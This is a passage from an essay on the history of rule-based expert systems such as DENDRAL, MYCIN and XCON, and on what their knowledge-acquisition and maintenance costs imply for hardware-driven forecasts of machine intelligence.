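# Expert systems as evidence for a software bottleneck in AI: knowledge acquisition, maintenance and brittleness

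## What expert systems were, and why they matter to forecasts of AI

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field using knowledge from human specialists, usually in the form of if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University built early examples from the mid-1960s on, for tasks such as working out the structure of organic molecules and advising doctors on infections. In the 1980s companies sold expert systems, tools for making them and special computers for running them, and the main international conference on artificial intelligence, in Los Angeles in 1985, drew more than 7,500 people. By the 1990s the boom had ended and the term had mostly dropped out of use, though rules of the same kind remain common in ordinary business software.

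Some forecasters use the growth of computing power to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. Skeptics answer that faster computers do not supply the necessary software. They cite expert systems, which remained slow to build, expensive to maintain and unreliable outside their specialties even as computers improved enormously. How far this record supports the skeptics depends on how expert systems worked and what held them back.

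### Rules, and the engine that runs them

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define expert systems as programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise, and note that "expert" implies narrowness as well as competence. They compare these systems with a payroll program, which also contains specialist knowledge, about accounting and tax. A conventional programmer writes that knowledge as a fixed series of steps that turns a salary into a payslip, so if an employee wants to know how two more deductions would change the tax, somebody has to recode the program. If the tax knowledge is stored as separate statements, the computer can use the same statements to produce the payslip and to answer the employee's question. A tutorial from the height of the boom, *Knowledge Based Systems Concepts Techniques Examples* (1985), summarized the approach as "Don't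 tell the program what to do, tell it what to know."

An expert system has two main parts, which Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, call the knowledge base and the inference engine. The knowledge base holds what the specialists supplied. If it contains only if-then rules, "rule base" is more exact, and "knowledge base" is better kept for collections that also hold facts and concepts. The inference engine is the general-purpose part of the program, which decides which rules apply and draws the conclusions. It contains nothing specific to tax or medicine, so in principle a builder can replace one rule base with another.

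The rules in an expert system are written by a knowledge engineer. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the job as applying the tools of AI research to difficult practical problems that need experts' knowledge. The knowledge engineer interviews specialists and turns what they say into rules. Bobrow and colleagues advise watching experts solve real cases as well, because an expert's description of a method can differ from what the expert does. The knowledge engineer then works through test cases by hand, following the draft rules exactly, while the expert points out missing steps.

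### A rule base with four rules

Suppose a bakery wants a program that explains bad loaves, and a knowledge engineer has got this far:

1. IF the dough grew by less than half in an hour AND the crumb is dense, THEN the yeast failed.
2. IF the yeast failed AND the water was above 50 °C, THEN hot water killed the yeast.
3. IF the yeast failed AND the packet is past its date, THEN the yeast was stale.
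4. IF hot water killed the yeast, THEN advise the baker to use water at 40 °C.

An inference engine can use these rules in two directions. Forward chaining runs from facts to conclusions. Suppose the baker reports at the start that the dough grew by a fifth, the crumb is dense, the water was at 60 °C and the packet is in date. The engine compares the IF part of every rule with these facts. Rules 2 and 3 both need the fact that the yeast failed, which is not on the list yet, so only rule 1 applies, and the engine adds "the yeast failed". On the next pass both conditions of rule 2 hold, so the engine adds "hot water killed the yeast". Rule 3 does not apply because the packet is in date. On the third pass rule 4 applies, and the engine prints the advice. No rule can then add anything new, so the engine stops.

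Backward chaining runs from a hypothesis to the facts it needs. In this example, the engine starts with an empty list of facts and the hypothesis that the yeast was stale. Rule 3 has that conclusion, and it requires failed yeast and an expired packet. Rule 1 can establish that the yeast failed, but no rule supplies the growth of the dough or the state of the crumb, so the engine asks the baker about both. The answers satisfy rule 1. The engine then asks for the date on the packet, finds that it has not expired, and rejects the hypothesis. It moves on to hot water, and because the yeast's failure is already on record, it needs only the temperature. If the baker had reported a light crumb, the engine would have rejected both hypotheses without asking about dates or temperatures. Backward chaining suits a consultation because it avoids such unnecessary questions.

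The software firm Amzi also calls forward and backward chaining data-driven and goal-driven reasoning in its guide to building expert systems. The choice between them affects the people who write the rules as well as those who answer the questions. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, argues that an expert has to be able to predict how a new rule will affect the others, so he prefers the forward chaining of DENDRAL, Stanford's chemistry program, to the backward chaining of MYCIN, its program for infections.

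Either way, the engine can show its reasoning. If the baker wants to know why the program is asking about the crumb, the program can display rule 1 and the hypothesis it is testing. Buchanan counts this transparency among the three marks of an expert system, along with usefulness and high performance. He contrasts expert systems with statistical pattern recognition, which by 1981 performed well on many important problems but, in his view, gave little insight to anyone who retraced the algebra.

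### Three troubles

The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck is the limit on building an expert system that comes from how slowly people can put knowledge into it by hand. In the bakery, the knowledge engineer has to turn a remark such as "the dough looked sluggish" into a growth figure and a time, then check whether other bakers agree. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, estimated that the knowledge base of his AL/X system grew by about two rules a week once people had found and corrected the errors. At that rate, a thousand rules take nearly ten years. Michie gave this informal estimate to Buchanan privately, though Buchanan thought work on MYCIN had gone at a comparable pace. Bobrow and colleagues, who had five more years of commercial experience to draw on, write that a small demonstration took a few months to build, while a large system in actual use took years to build and tens of worker-years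 of labour.

Knowledge acquisition was slow partly because of the experts. The best experts are the people an organisation can least spare, and much of the knowledge they use is not in textbooks. Experts in the same field can also work differently. At the oil-services company Schlumberger, the builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, a program for interpreting measurements of tilted rock layers in boreholes, learned late in the project that the expert behind their initial knowledge base worked in a very different style from many of his peers. At Xerox, the team behind Pride, a program for designing the paper paths in copiers, wrote a document of over 20 closely typed pages, with more than 100 pages of appendices, before writing any code.

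The maintenance burden is the continuing work of changing a rule base so that it stays correct as the world it describes changes. This work is needed even if the system took little effort to build. If the bakery switches to a yeast that tolerates water at 55 °C, rule 2 becomes wrong, and somebody has to notice. That is easy with four rules, but in a large collection the rules interact. Buchanan reports that, apart from blatant contradictions, neither a program nor a knowledge engineer could catch the incompatibilities between several experts' contributions, so one expert had to watch over the whole collection.

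In one extreme case, a team at Xerox spent three months on a prototype called DARN, which was meant to help technicians repair a troublesome disk unit. The project then stopped for three months for outside reasons, and by the time work resumed Xerox had replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board. The knowledge base was obsolete before anyone had seriously used it. Bobrow and colleagues describe a budget problem that was probably more typical, in which a company admired a prototype, worked out too late what further development and upkeep would cost, and ended the project. Bobrow and colleagues still thought separate rules were easier to change than conventional code, and they judged that XCON, a Digital Equipment program whose rule base had to change every year, was well worth its high upkeep.

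Brittleness is failure on cases that the builders did not foresee, usually without any sign that the system cannot handle them. It limits what the finished system can do, and it can remain even when there is plenty of money for building and upkeep. The bakery program, for example, can misdiagnose a rye loaf. Rye dough rises poorly whatever the yeast does, so the growth is small and the crumb dense. If the yeast packet is also a week past its date, the engine concludes that the yeast was stale, as it would for a white loaf, because no rule mentions flour. If the baker then buys new yeast, the next rye loaf will be dense too.

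In 1981 Buchanan listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the characteristics of expert systems, and Bobrow and colleagues made the same complaint five years later. Some programs had a partial safeguard. MYCIN, for example, warned the user when too many facts about a patient were missing for it to reach a reliable conclusion. But this did not help when a rule was missing, because the program could not detect the absence of a rule that nobody had written. The obvious cure was to give the program the general knowledge that a person falls back on, but that was out of reach, and Bobrow and colleagues called common sense a "tar pit" that builders should avoid.

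One medical program, INTERNIST, did try for breadth. After more than ten years of work by the physician Jack Myers with colleagues and students, it covered about 500 diseases, or roughly 30 percent of internal medicine. According to Buchanan, it did so with fairly shallow associations between diseases and their signs. The labor of building expert systems therefore helped to keep them narrow. Hiring more knowledge engineers produces more rules, but it is much less clear that it produces rules for cases nobody has thought of.

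### What the record would have to show

A hardware-driven forecast is a prediction of when machine intelligence will arrive that rests mainly on the growth of computing power; the best-known come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In its simplest form the forecaster estimates the computing power $C$ that a human-like mind requires, takes the power $c$ that an affordable machine delivers now, and observes that this power doubles every $d$ years. The hardware is then ready after

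$$d \cdot \log_2 (C/c)$$

years. The logarithm makes the method forgiving. If the estimate of $C$ is a thousand times too low, the forecast slips by only ten doublings, or fifteen years at a doubling every eighteen months. But the formula has no term for the program. The forecaster has to add the assumption that suitable software will exist by then, or will follow soon after.

The software-bottleneck objection attacks that assumption. It is the reply that knowing how to write the programs, and not computing power, sets the pace. On this view machine intelligence arrives at the later of two dates, the one when the hardware suffices and the one when people know what to run on it, and a smooth curve for computing power fixes only the former. Expert systems look like a ready-made precedent, since here was a period in which machines got much faster and the useful programs still came slowly. For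 the precedent to count against hardware-driven forecasts, though, the answer to each of these questions has to be yes:

1. Was human labour the limit?
2. Would that limit have remained if the builders had had far more computing power?
3. Does the same limit hold for later methods?

The questions apply to MYCIN, XCON and Cyc, a forty-year effort to write down common sense, and the answers may differ between them.

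Some projects ended for reasons other than labour. DARN ended because of a new circuit board, and other programs succeeded or failed depending on whether people were willing to use them. In the Dipmeter Advisor, the user interface took up 42 percent of the memory and the knowledge base 22 percent. Memory is a poor measure of effort, but these figures suggest that much of the work was ordinary programming. Teknowledge, a company that built expert systems for customers, used to end its presentations by claiming that knowledge engineering was more than software engineering, and later added that it was "not much more."

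The role of computing power is more complicated than in the skeptics' version. A machine a thousand times faster would run the bakery rules sooner and make the same mistake about rye, but slow machines did cause problems. The first Dipmeter Advisor was too slow to be useful to the experts, so Schlumberger rebuilt it for a Xerox personal computer, finishing in 1983. Bobrow and colleagues also describe more ambitious programs, which reasoned from the principles of their subject instead of from rules of thumb. One of them, SOPHIE, could work out which part of a faulty device might have broken. On the computers of 1986 such programs were too slow for large practical problems, and only researchers used them. Some of the brittleness of the commercial systems may therefore have had a hardware cause, although the deeper programs also needed people to write down fairly complete knowledge of a subject,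 which was no less work.

Most of the argument depends on whether this limit also applies to later methods. The labour limit applies to programs whose knowledge people enter by hand. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter on drawing knowledge from data, describes human experts as the main plausible source of a program's knowledge "until recently", and in 1981 Buchanan had listed learning from experience among the things that builders did not yet understand well enough to use. If a program can learn from data, and learns more as it gets more computing power, then the computing power that hardware-driven forecasts rely on also overcomes the old limit. A skeptic can still answer that somebody first had to find the learning method, and that trends in computing power did not predict when that would happen.

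## MYCIN and the cost of getting knowledge out of experts

### DENDRAL and the chemist

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began work on DENDRAL at Stanford in 1965. The program interpreted data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. From this record, a chemist has to infer which molecule would break up that way. DENDRAL generated structures that fitted the chemical formula, predicted the fragments each would produce, and ranked the structures by how well these predictions matched the record.

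Some formulas had millions of candidate structures, and narrowing them down took chemical knowledge. Much of that knowledge came from Carl Djerassi, a leading mass spectrometrist. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum recalls that his group won Djerassi over by deliberately showing him poor results. Djerassi called them stupid, the group asked what he knew that they didn't, and he began to explain ketones, ethers, sulphur compounds and other families. Under one rule, the program rejected any candidate with a bond between two oxygen atoms, because such molecules are unstable. Once it had joined the two atoms, it could drop every larger structure containing the pair.

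Early versions of DENDRAL held chemical facts in the code itself. A function named WEIGHT returned 12 for carbon, and a programmer had to rewrite it whenever a new isotope came up. The group moved such facts into tables, and around 1967 it turned to rules because, according to Feigenbaum, new knowledge was accumulating so fast that the program would soon have been too rigid to change. MYCIN's builders write in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their 1984 book, that the DENDRAL work had already made the bottleneck obvious, and they cite a 1970 paper. They add that DENDRAL had to run in 64K of working memory, so they gave it only the facts they expected it to need, and new test cases kept exposing missing ones.

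### How a rule got into MYCIN

MYCIN grew out of a search by Feigenbaum's group for medical problems where it could repeat the DENDRAL approach. While looking into drug interactions, the group met Stanley Cohen, a professor of pharmacology, who then worked with Ted Shortliffe, a medical student who knew computer science. Their program diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. DENDRAL had kept much of its knowledge in ordinary code, and the MYCIN team wanted to see whether rules alone could handle a subject as complicated as medicine.

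*Knowledge Engineering* reproduces an exchange from 1974 in which a user adds rule 200 to MYCIN. In paraphrase, the rule is that if the culture came from the blood and the organism is rod-shaped, is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), grows without oxygen, and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. MYCIN prompted the user to rate the certainty of the conclusion on a scale of 1 to 10. The user typed 9, which MYCIN stored as 0.9. It then printed its own wording of the rule for the user to approve.

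The 0.9 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. It records a specialist's judgement, so nobody had to count how often such patients turned out to have bacteroides. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainty factors $x$ and $y$, MYCIN combined them as

$$x + y(1-x)$$

Each new piece of evidence therefore closes part of the remaining gap to certainty. Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.76, in either order. Feigenbaum admitted that the scheme was ad hoc, but he thought rigor mattered less than whether doctors could follow it.

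Typing in a rule was quick compared with finding out whether it was right. The expert told the knowledge engineer what to add or change, the engineer made the change and reran some old cases, and the two discussed anything that had gone wrong. The expert then tried new cases until another problem appeared, and they began again. They stopped when the program had handled a substantial number of cases without trouble.

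The bakery program from the previous section shows why one pass was seldom enough. The program wrongly diagnoses stale yeast as the cause of a dense rye loaf, and the baker objects. The knowledge engineer fixes the mistake by adding a condition to rule 1 that the flour must be wheat, then reruns the old cases. The records of those cases don't include the type of flour, so rule 1 no longer applies to any of them, and the program gives no diagnosis for white loaves it used to diagnose correctly. The baker suggests assuming wheat unless the user says otherwise. That repairs the old cases, but the program will still be wrong about rye whenever a user forgets to mention the flour.

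MYCIN's builders thought this slow loop was one of the key problems in building an expert system, so they wrote programs to run the test cases in batches overnight and record how the advice had changed. But especially in the early years, they spent much of their time on work outside the loop. When a specialist suggested a new kind of knowledge, the programmers would have to change the code before MYCIN could use it efficiently, or at all. They also spent a good deal of time learning how the specialists thought about infectious disease. A count of rules per day leaves out this large amount of programming and study, which also limited MYCIN.

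### Why knowledge became the scarce input

In 1977 Feigenbaum called acquiring domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building expert systems. He also argued that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference, so a program had to be rich in knowledge even if it was poor in methods.

His main evidence came from DENDRAL. Between about 1966 and 1968 the group added more and more chemistry while keeping much the same search procedure, and the answers kept improving. In a later case, an amine with twenty carbon atoms, DENDRAL's knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidates. When the group added nuclear magnetic resonance data and a simple theory for interpreting them, only the correct structure remained. That reduction was not due to knowledge alone, since the group had also added new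 measurements.

MYCIN provided similar evidence. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, reports that simple backward chaining was adequate for expert-level reasoning, which mildly surprised the builders. Other teams could also reuse the engine. For PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests, the knowledge engineers replaced the infection rules in a version of MYCIN with rules about lungs.

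If Feigenbaum was right, labour was the scarce input. A team could write an inference engine once and copy it for free. But every new subject needed its own rules, which came from long conversations with a few busy experts, and faster computers did not shorten those conversations.

The DENDRAL experiments are weaker evidence against a hardware bottleneck than this suggests. They show that adding knowledge helped when the search method and the machine stayed the same, but not what would have happened with the same knowledge and vastly more search, which nobody could have tried. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that his group had only a fraction of a shared computer and avoided large molecules for that reason. In chess, massive search did eventually work. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, points out that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997,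 relied on search with special hardware and owed little to expert systems. Feigenbaum also listed inadequate hardware among the problems knowledge engineers faced in 1977, along with a shortage of trained knowledge engineers.

### Hours, weeks and rules per day

PUFF has the best-documented development effort. Its 55 rules took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the knowledge engineers' time, or under an hour and under two working days per rule. The team extracted the rules from 100 patient cases, chosen to cover the range of lung diseases, and the gaps they exposed sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the expert.

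People often say that knowledge engineers building expert systems write a few rules a day each, usually without citing a project or a count. Figures from named projects are mostly lower. PUFF's total implies at least half a rule a day, and the AL/X project managed slightly less, at Michie's two corrected rules a week. The gap may come from which part of a project people were counting. *Knowledge Engineering* describes a slow start, in which the engineer and the expert agree on concepts and vocabulary, then rapid growth of the rule base, then meticulous testing. A few rules a day is believable for the middle of a project but looks too high as an average over the whole. At three rules a day, one person could write a thousand rules in about a year and a half, but at Michie's rate it would take about ten years.

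PUFF was also a favourable case, because the subject was small, the inference engine already existed, and the team had a decade of practice. INTERNIST still did not cover all of internal medicine after more than ten years of work. MYCIN fell between the two, and its cost is harder to separate out because the same people were inventing the methods and filling the rule base. They worked on it from 1972 until 1978, when they retired the infectious-disease rules.

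### How good was the finished program?

MYCIN and PUFF both performed well. In a preliminary evaluation of MYCIN, a majority of an expert panel judged its decisions to be the same as their own or just as good in 90 percent of cases. PUFF agreed with the expert's diagnosis in roughly 90 to 100 percent of 150 cases that the team had not used to write its rules, depending on the disease and on how exactly the severity had to match.

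Victor Yu and colleagues published a stricter test of MYCIN in 1979. For each of ten patients with meningitis, they collected recommended treatments from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and added the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated the treatments without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, so the result supports calling MYCIN as good as the specialists but not better. The specialists' low scores also show how much experts in this field disagreed, which makes it hard to say what a correct rule would be.

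Doctors never used MYCIN on the wards. Its builders had planned to test it there but dropped the plan. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes the decision to what they had learned about how hard it was to put such a program into clinical practice, and does not cite poor advice or the effort of writing rules. MYCIN is therefore good evidence that rules were slow to write, but much weaker evidence that this kept expert systems out of use.

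### What the experts could not say

Knowledge engineers needed long interviews partly because experts cannot simply recite what they know. Feigenbaum wrote in 1977 that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and cited the long apprenticeship of doctors and doctoral students as a sign of this. No medical textbook of the time contained PUFF's 55 rules. Feigenbaum thought an interviewer could still get at this knowledge by working through many specific cases with the expert. In 2007 he told the Computer History Museum more bluntly that he did not believe in tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. He thought such knowledge stayed tacit only until somebody did the interview.

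Others thought the problem was more fundamental. Gaines recalls chairing a British meeting in the early 1980s on whether to fund expert systems, where eminent cognitive psychologists explained to enthusiastic computer scientists why modelling human expertise was unlikely to be effective or useful. Gaines himself argues that people wrongly picture expertise as a substance that someone possesses and can hand over. Observers see an expert performing well, including in situations that are new to the expert, and guess that a stock of knowledge lies behind the performance.

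If Feigenbaum is right, the bottleneck is a matter of labour, and more interviews will eventually produce the missing rules. Gaines's view implies that some of what the expert does never becomes a rule, however long the interviews go on. PUFF supports Feigenbaum for small subjects with well-defined data, since its rules took less than 50 hours to obtain and worked on new patients. It is much weaker evidence about subjects in which experts often meet something unfamiliar.

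Even a good interview could lose the reasons behind an expert's rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN, argues that the system's rules are compressed forms of underlying models of disease, and that leaving out the models makes the system harder to understand and modify. MYCIN's builders came to a similar view. Their rules looked the same whether they recorded a coincidence, such as left-handed people having more *E. coli* infections at one hospital, or a cause, such as streptomycin making some patients deaf. MYCIN could reason well without the distinction, but someone revising the rules years later would want to know which ones were likely to hold at another hospital.

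### Tools for the experts

One way to reduce the labour was to let experts enter and correct rules themselves. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* lists a program for this purpose as one of MYCIN's three main parts, along with the programs that ran consultations and explained the results. The most ambitious version was TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis wrote for his doctoral thesis in 1976. When an expert disagreed with one of MYCIN's diagnoses, TEIRESIAS led the expert back through the reasoning to the step that had gone wrong. The expert then corrected a rule or wrote a new one, and TEIRESIAS reran the case to check the result. It also used patterns it found in the existing rules to suggest what a new rule might contain.

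The builders considered TEIRESIAS a highly successful experiment, but the infectious-disease specialists never used the whole program routinely. By then the builders had also given up two assumptions that had made the idea attractive. The first was that experts would write new rules without looking at the old ones. Some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor without something to compare it with. The second was that experts would not need to understand how the engine worked, but to write a rule properly, an expert sometimes had to know how the program would use it.

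Other tools checked rules for mistakes. One, written for ONCOCIN, a later Stanford medical program, looked for contradictions, redundancies and gaps. If someone added a rule to the bakery program that the yeast had failed whenever the dough grew by less than half, a checker could report that rule 1 was now unnecessary, since the new rule would apply every time rule 1 did. It would not report that both rules were wrong about rye, because it could only compare rules with one another and had no information about bread.

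In 1986 Gaines and John Boose started a series of workshops on knowledge acquisition. They planned the first for about 40 specialists but received some 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend. By 2000 there had been 30 such meetings, with over 1,000 papers. That year Gaines said that transferring expertise from people to computers had proved feasible in some fields, but that the large-scale transfer that had excited industry in the 1980s "has failed to materialize". He had helped to found the field, so he had little reason to play down its results.

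### Learning the rules from examples

The alternative to interviewing experts was to have a program derive the rules from data. Djerassi had learned mass spectrometry by studying thousands of spectra, so Feigenbaum's group wrote a program, Meta-DENDRAL, to derive rules from the spectra of molecules with known structures. It worked in three stages. It first listed the ways each molecule could have broken to produce each peak in its spectrum. It then searched for rules, starting with a general rule that allowed anything to break and making it more specific step by step for as long as the data supported it. Finally, it tested the resulting rules against counterexamples, merged those that rested on the same evidence, and adjusted the rest.

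Meta-DENDRAL rediscovered some rules that the group had already got from chemists. It also found new ones for a family of ringed molecules that chemists had not fully worked out, and the group published them in a leading chemistry journal in 1976. This was remarkable for a program of the 1970s, but it depended on a lot of earlier human work. The group knew what form a useful rule would take because it had spent years writing such rules by hand for DENDRAL. Feigenbaum also stressed in 2007 that the new rules covered only a narrow class of compounds.

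Similar methods appeared elsewhere. By 1970 Donald Waterman had written a program that learned rules for poker, and Gaines counts Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky's 1980 program, which learned rules for diagnosing plant diseases, among the breakthroughs of the period. Ross Quinlan developed programs that learned decision trees, which are sequences of questions leading to an answer. Given a few hundred records of good and bad loaves, such a program would find the question that best separated good from bad, perhaps whether the packet was out of date, and then repeat the process within each resulting group. Each path from the first question to an answer amounts to an if-then rule, obtained without interviewing a baker.

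Somebody still had to keep records in useful terms. *Knowledge Engineering* says that learning from examples might bypass the difficult early stage of agreeing on concepts, if the records' terminology was good enough for solving the problem. If the bakery's records left out the flour, the program could not learn the rule about rye. The MYCIN team did not try these methods on MYCIN. Hospital records could in principle have supplied the examples, and by 1982 another program, RX, was looking for plausible associations in patient records.

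Feigenbaum later described the aftermath of Meta-DENDRAL as a tremendous disappointment. Tom Mitchell, then a student at Stanford, generalized its method, and Feigenbaum expected others to build on it. Instead, he said, the field turned to statistical machine learning. Statistical methods did not produce the readable rules he cared about, but like Meta-DENDRAL they got their knowledge from data, so more data and faster computers could replace some of the knowledge engineer's work.

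## XCON at Digital Equipment: a rule base that had to change every year

MYCIN's builders retired its infection rules before any hospital depended on them, so the project is weak evidence about how much work it takes to keep a rule base current. XCON is much better evidence because Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, used it for about a decade while the company's products changed. The company began using it in January 1980 to work out how to assemble the machines its customers had ordered.

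### Checking an order for a VAX

Digital let customers choose from a long list of options for its processors, while most other makers sold a few standard models. John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who built XCON, wrote in *The Formative Years* (1981) that most of the systems Digital sold were therefore one of a kind. A typical machine in Digital's new VAX line had about 90 components, and customers often forgot some of them. In 1980 about a fifth of the orders that reached Digital's assembly plants were incomplete. Employees called technical editors checked each order, worked out where everything should go, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

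*R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives examples of what they had to know. One master tape drive could control up to seven slave drives, so if a customer ordered one master and ten slaves, somebody had to add a part that turned one slave into a second master. Circuit boards plugged into backplanes, which were frames with either four or nine slots, and a box had room for five of the four-slot ones. A nine-slot backplane could usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third, because one regulator powered the first two places, another powered the rest, and all the boards in a backplane had to draw on the same regulator.

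In 1979 customers could choose from about 420 components for the first VAX model, the VAX-11/780. A configurer needed to know roughly eight facts about each component, such as its voltage and size, or more than 3,300 facts in all. Nobody had written down many of the constraints on combining the components.

Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for the task and failed each time. McDermott's explanation is that the task needed too much knowledge for ordinary programming tools. Configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. Someone writing a fixed procedure would need to know in advance what to do in every situation, but the experts could not supply all of this knowledge, because they recalled much of it only when they saw a program make a mistake. McDermott had an obvious stake in this explanation, and he says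 little about how the earlier programs worked.

Digital was cautious after these failures. When McDermott and a colleague visited in December 1978, the manager responsible for the problem would not pay for an expert system, so they offered to build a small prototype first. They chose to start with the VAX-11/780 because Digital's older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components. McDermott later thought that if they had started with the PDP-11, Digital would probably never have adopted the program. He named it R1, a pun on "are one", after a joke about a man who four years earlier couldn't say "knowledge engineer" and now "are one". Digital renamed it XCON.

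### How XCON worked

McDermott wrote the first version of XCON in OPS4, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon, and his group later rewrote it in OPS5. An OPS program keeps its rules in one store and the facts about the current case in another, called working memory. For XCON, McDermott added a database describing each component. The inference engine chains forward, as in the bakery example. It applies one rule on each cycle, and a rule can add, change or delete facts.

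McDermott prints one rule in English. In plainer words, it is roughly:

- IF the program is placing circuit boards in backplanes, AND it has chosen a board to try next, AND that board is a multiplexer (which connects several terminals to the computer), AND the board has no panel space yet, AND a suitable backplane has enough free slots for it, THEN start checking whether there is panel space.

The original also requires values for the backplane's electrical load and its position in the box. The rule interrupts one subtask, placing boards, to start another, because a multiplexer needs room on the cabinet's panel as well as a slot. The rule does not place the multiplexer.

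Dividing the work into subtasks kept the rules short. Each rule's first condition names its subtask, so the rule can omit checks on anything earlier subtasks have settled. For example, the program has to match slave tape drives to masters before it can decide which cable the masters go on. Of the 480 rules that McDermott extracted from Digital's experts, 96 determine when to start a subtask and 384 determine how to extend a partly finished configuration.

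XCON hardly ever had to undo a step. McDermott had expected it to propose arrangements, then test them and reject the bad ones, much as DENDRAL proposed molecules and ranked them. He found that if the program handled the components in the right order, and had enough knowledge to choose the next one, it could place each component correctly the first time, so he never needed the rules he had planned for detecting bad configurations and recovering from them. His group did need search later, when it added a feature for arranging cabinets in the customer's computer room.

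Often several rules applied at once, and the OPS engine had to choose one. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched and some more, the engine picked the more specific rule, on the assumption that its author had written it for a special case. XCON relied heavily on this convention. A rule for multiplexers, for example, would run before a rule for boards in general without anyone having to specify the order.

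### From 250 rules to 10,000

The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules, took about three person-months to write, and could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. He then repeatedly gave it harder orders and corrected it with Digital's experts, much as MYCIN's builders had done. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, so special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

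McDermott puts the total effort up to the end of testing at less than a person-year, or more than three rules per working day, compared with about half a rule a day for PUFF, the lung program. Configuration knowledge was probably easier to get from experts. Digital had manuals for it, and an engineer there, Dick Caruso, had already divided the task into subtasks. The experts could also say fairly definitely whether a configuration would work, whereas infectious-disease specialists often disagreed about the right treatment.

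In October and November 1979 six experts checked XCON's configurations for the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and only two were at a level of detail that human configurers dealt with. Digital expected the program to soon get at least 90 percent of orders right, but it fell short. The 50 orders had covered only a tiny fraction of what customers might ask for. Between May and December 1980 the plants reported problems on about 40 percent of orders. The causes fell about evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, errors in the input, and complaints about configurations that were in fact correct. If each report concerned one problem, XCON's rules were at fault in about 16 percent of orders and its component data in another 8 percent.

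Digital had also started to want new things from the program. One plant manager complained that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, although this was one of the main reasons for building it. The plant assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it needed a plan for the order as it stood. McDermott and two Digital employees made the program configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that depended on them.

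| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple VAX-11/780 orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Delivery of the version that Digital tested |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewrite in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | New features, and support for the VAX-11/750 |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own staff took over maintenance |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 machines made in the US, and some others |
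| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing each year |
| 1989 | 10,129 | Other rule-based configuration programs in use alongside XCON |

Most of the disagreement about XCON's size disappears once the figures are dated. The count of 2,500 rules comes from *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an article that Polit, a Digital researcher, based on a talk he gave in 1983, and the count of 6,200 is from 1987. Writers who say that XCON "eventually" had 2,500 rules mistake a figure from the middle of its life for a final one. McDermott's count of 480 from early 1980 is lower than the 750 of a few months before because it covers only what he had learned from experts. Many of the other rules did internal work, such as looking up components or testing whether a subtask was complete.

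Digital needed a permanent staff for a program this size. In 1980 it set up a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to fit the program into the work of the plants. Each of the five who worked on the rules took about three months to become proficient in OPS5. According to Polit, the group needed about a year after delivery, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over the program.

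Accuracy improved as the rule base grew. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, university lecture notes that cite no source, reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders and was 95 to 98 percent accurate. The accuracy figure is plausible after six years of corrections, but it is hard to compare with the 1979 test, in which the experts counted mistakes in details that human configurers usually left out.

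### Three thousand changes a year

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about 50 percent of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Changing half of 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100, or about 12 every working day. With only the five maintainers Digital had in 1980, each would have had to change 620 rules a year, or about two and a half a day. With 20 maintainers, each would have had to change 155 a year, or about three a week. At Michie's estimate of two corrected rules per person a week, the work would take about 31 people. But he was describing the growth of a new knowledge base, and changing an existing rule may take more or less time than writing one.

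The 50 percent figure does not distinguish new rules from changes to old ones. Between Polit's count and the 1987 count, the rule base grew by 3,700 rules in about three years, or about 1,200 a year. If the 3,100 changes include these additions, Digital was altering about 1,900 existing rules a year. If they don't, Digital was adding or altering about 4,300 rules a year.

### Why the changes got harder

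Suppose Digital brings out a new multiplexer that needs panel space in two places. A maintainer adds its description to the component database. This is quite easy, if tedious; an engineer compiled the original 420 descriptions in about three person-months. But some rules assume that a multiplexer uses one stretch of panel, and the maintainer has to find them all.

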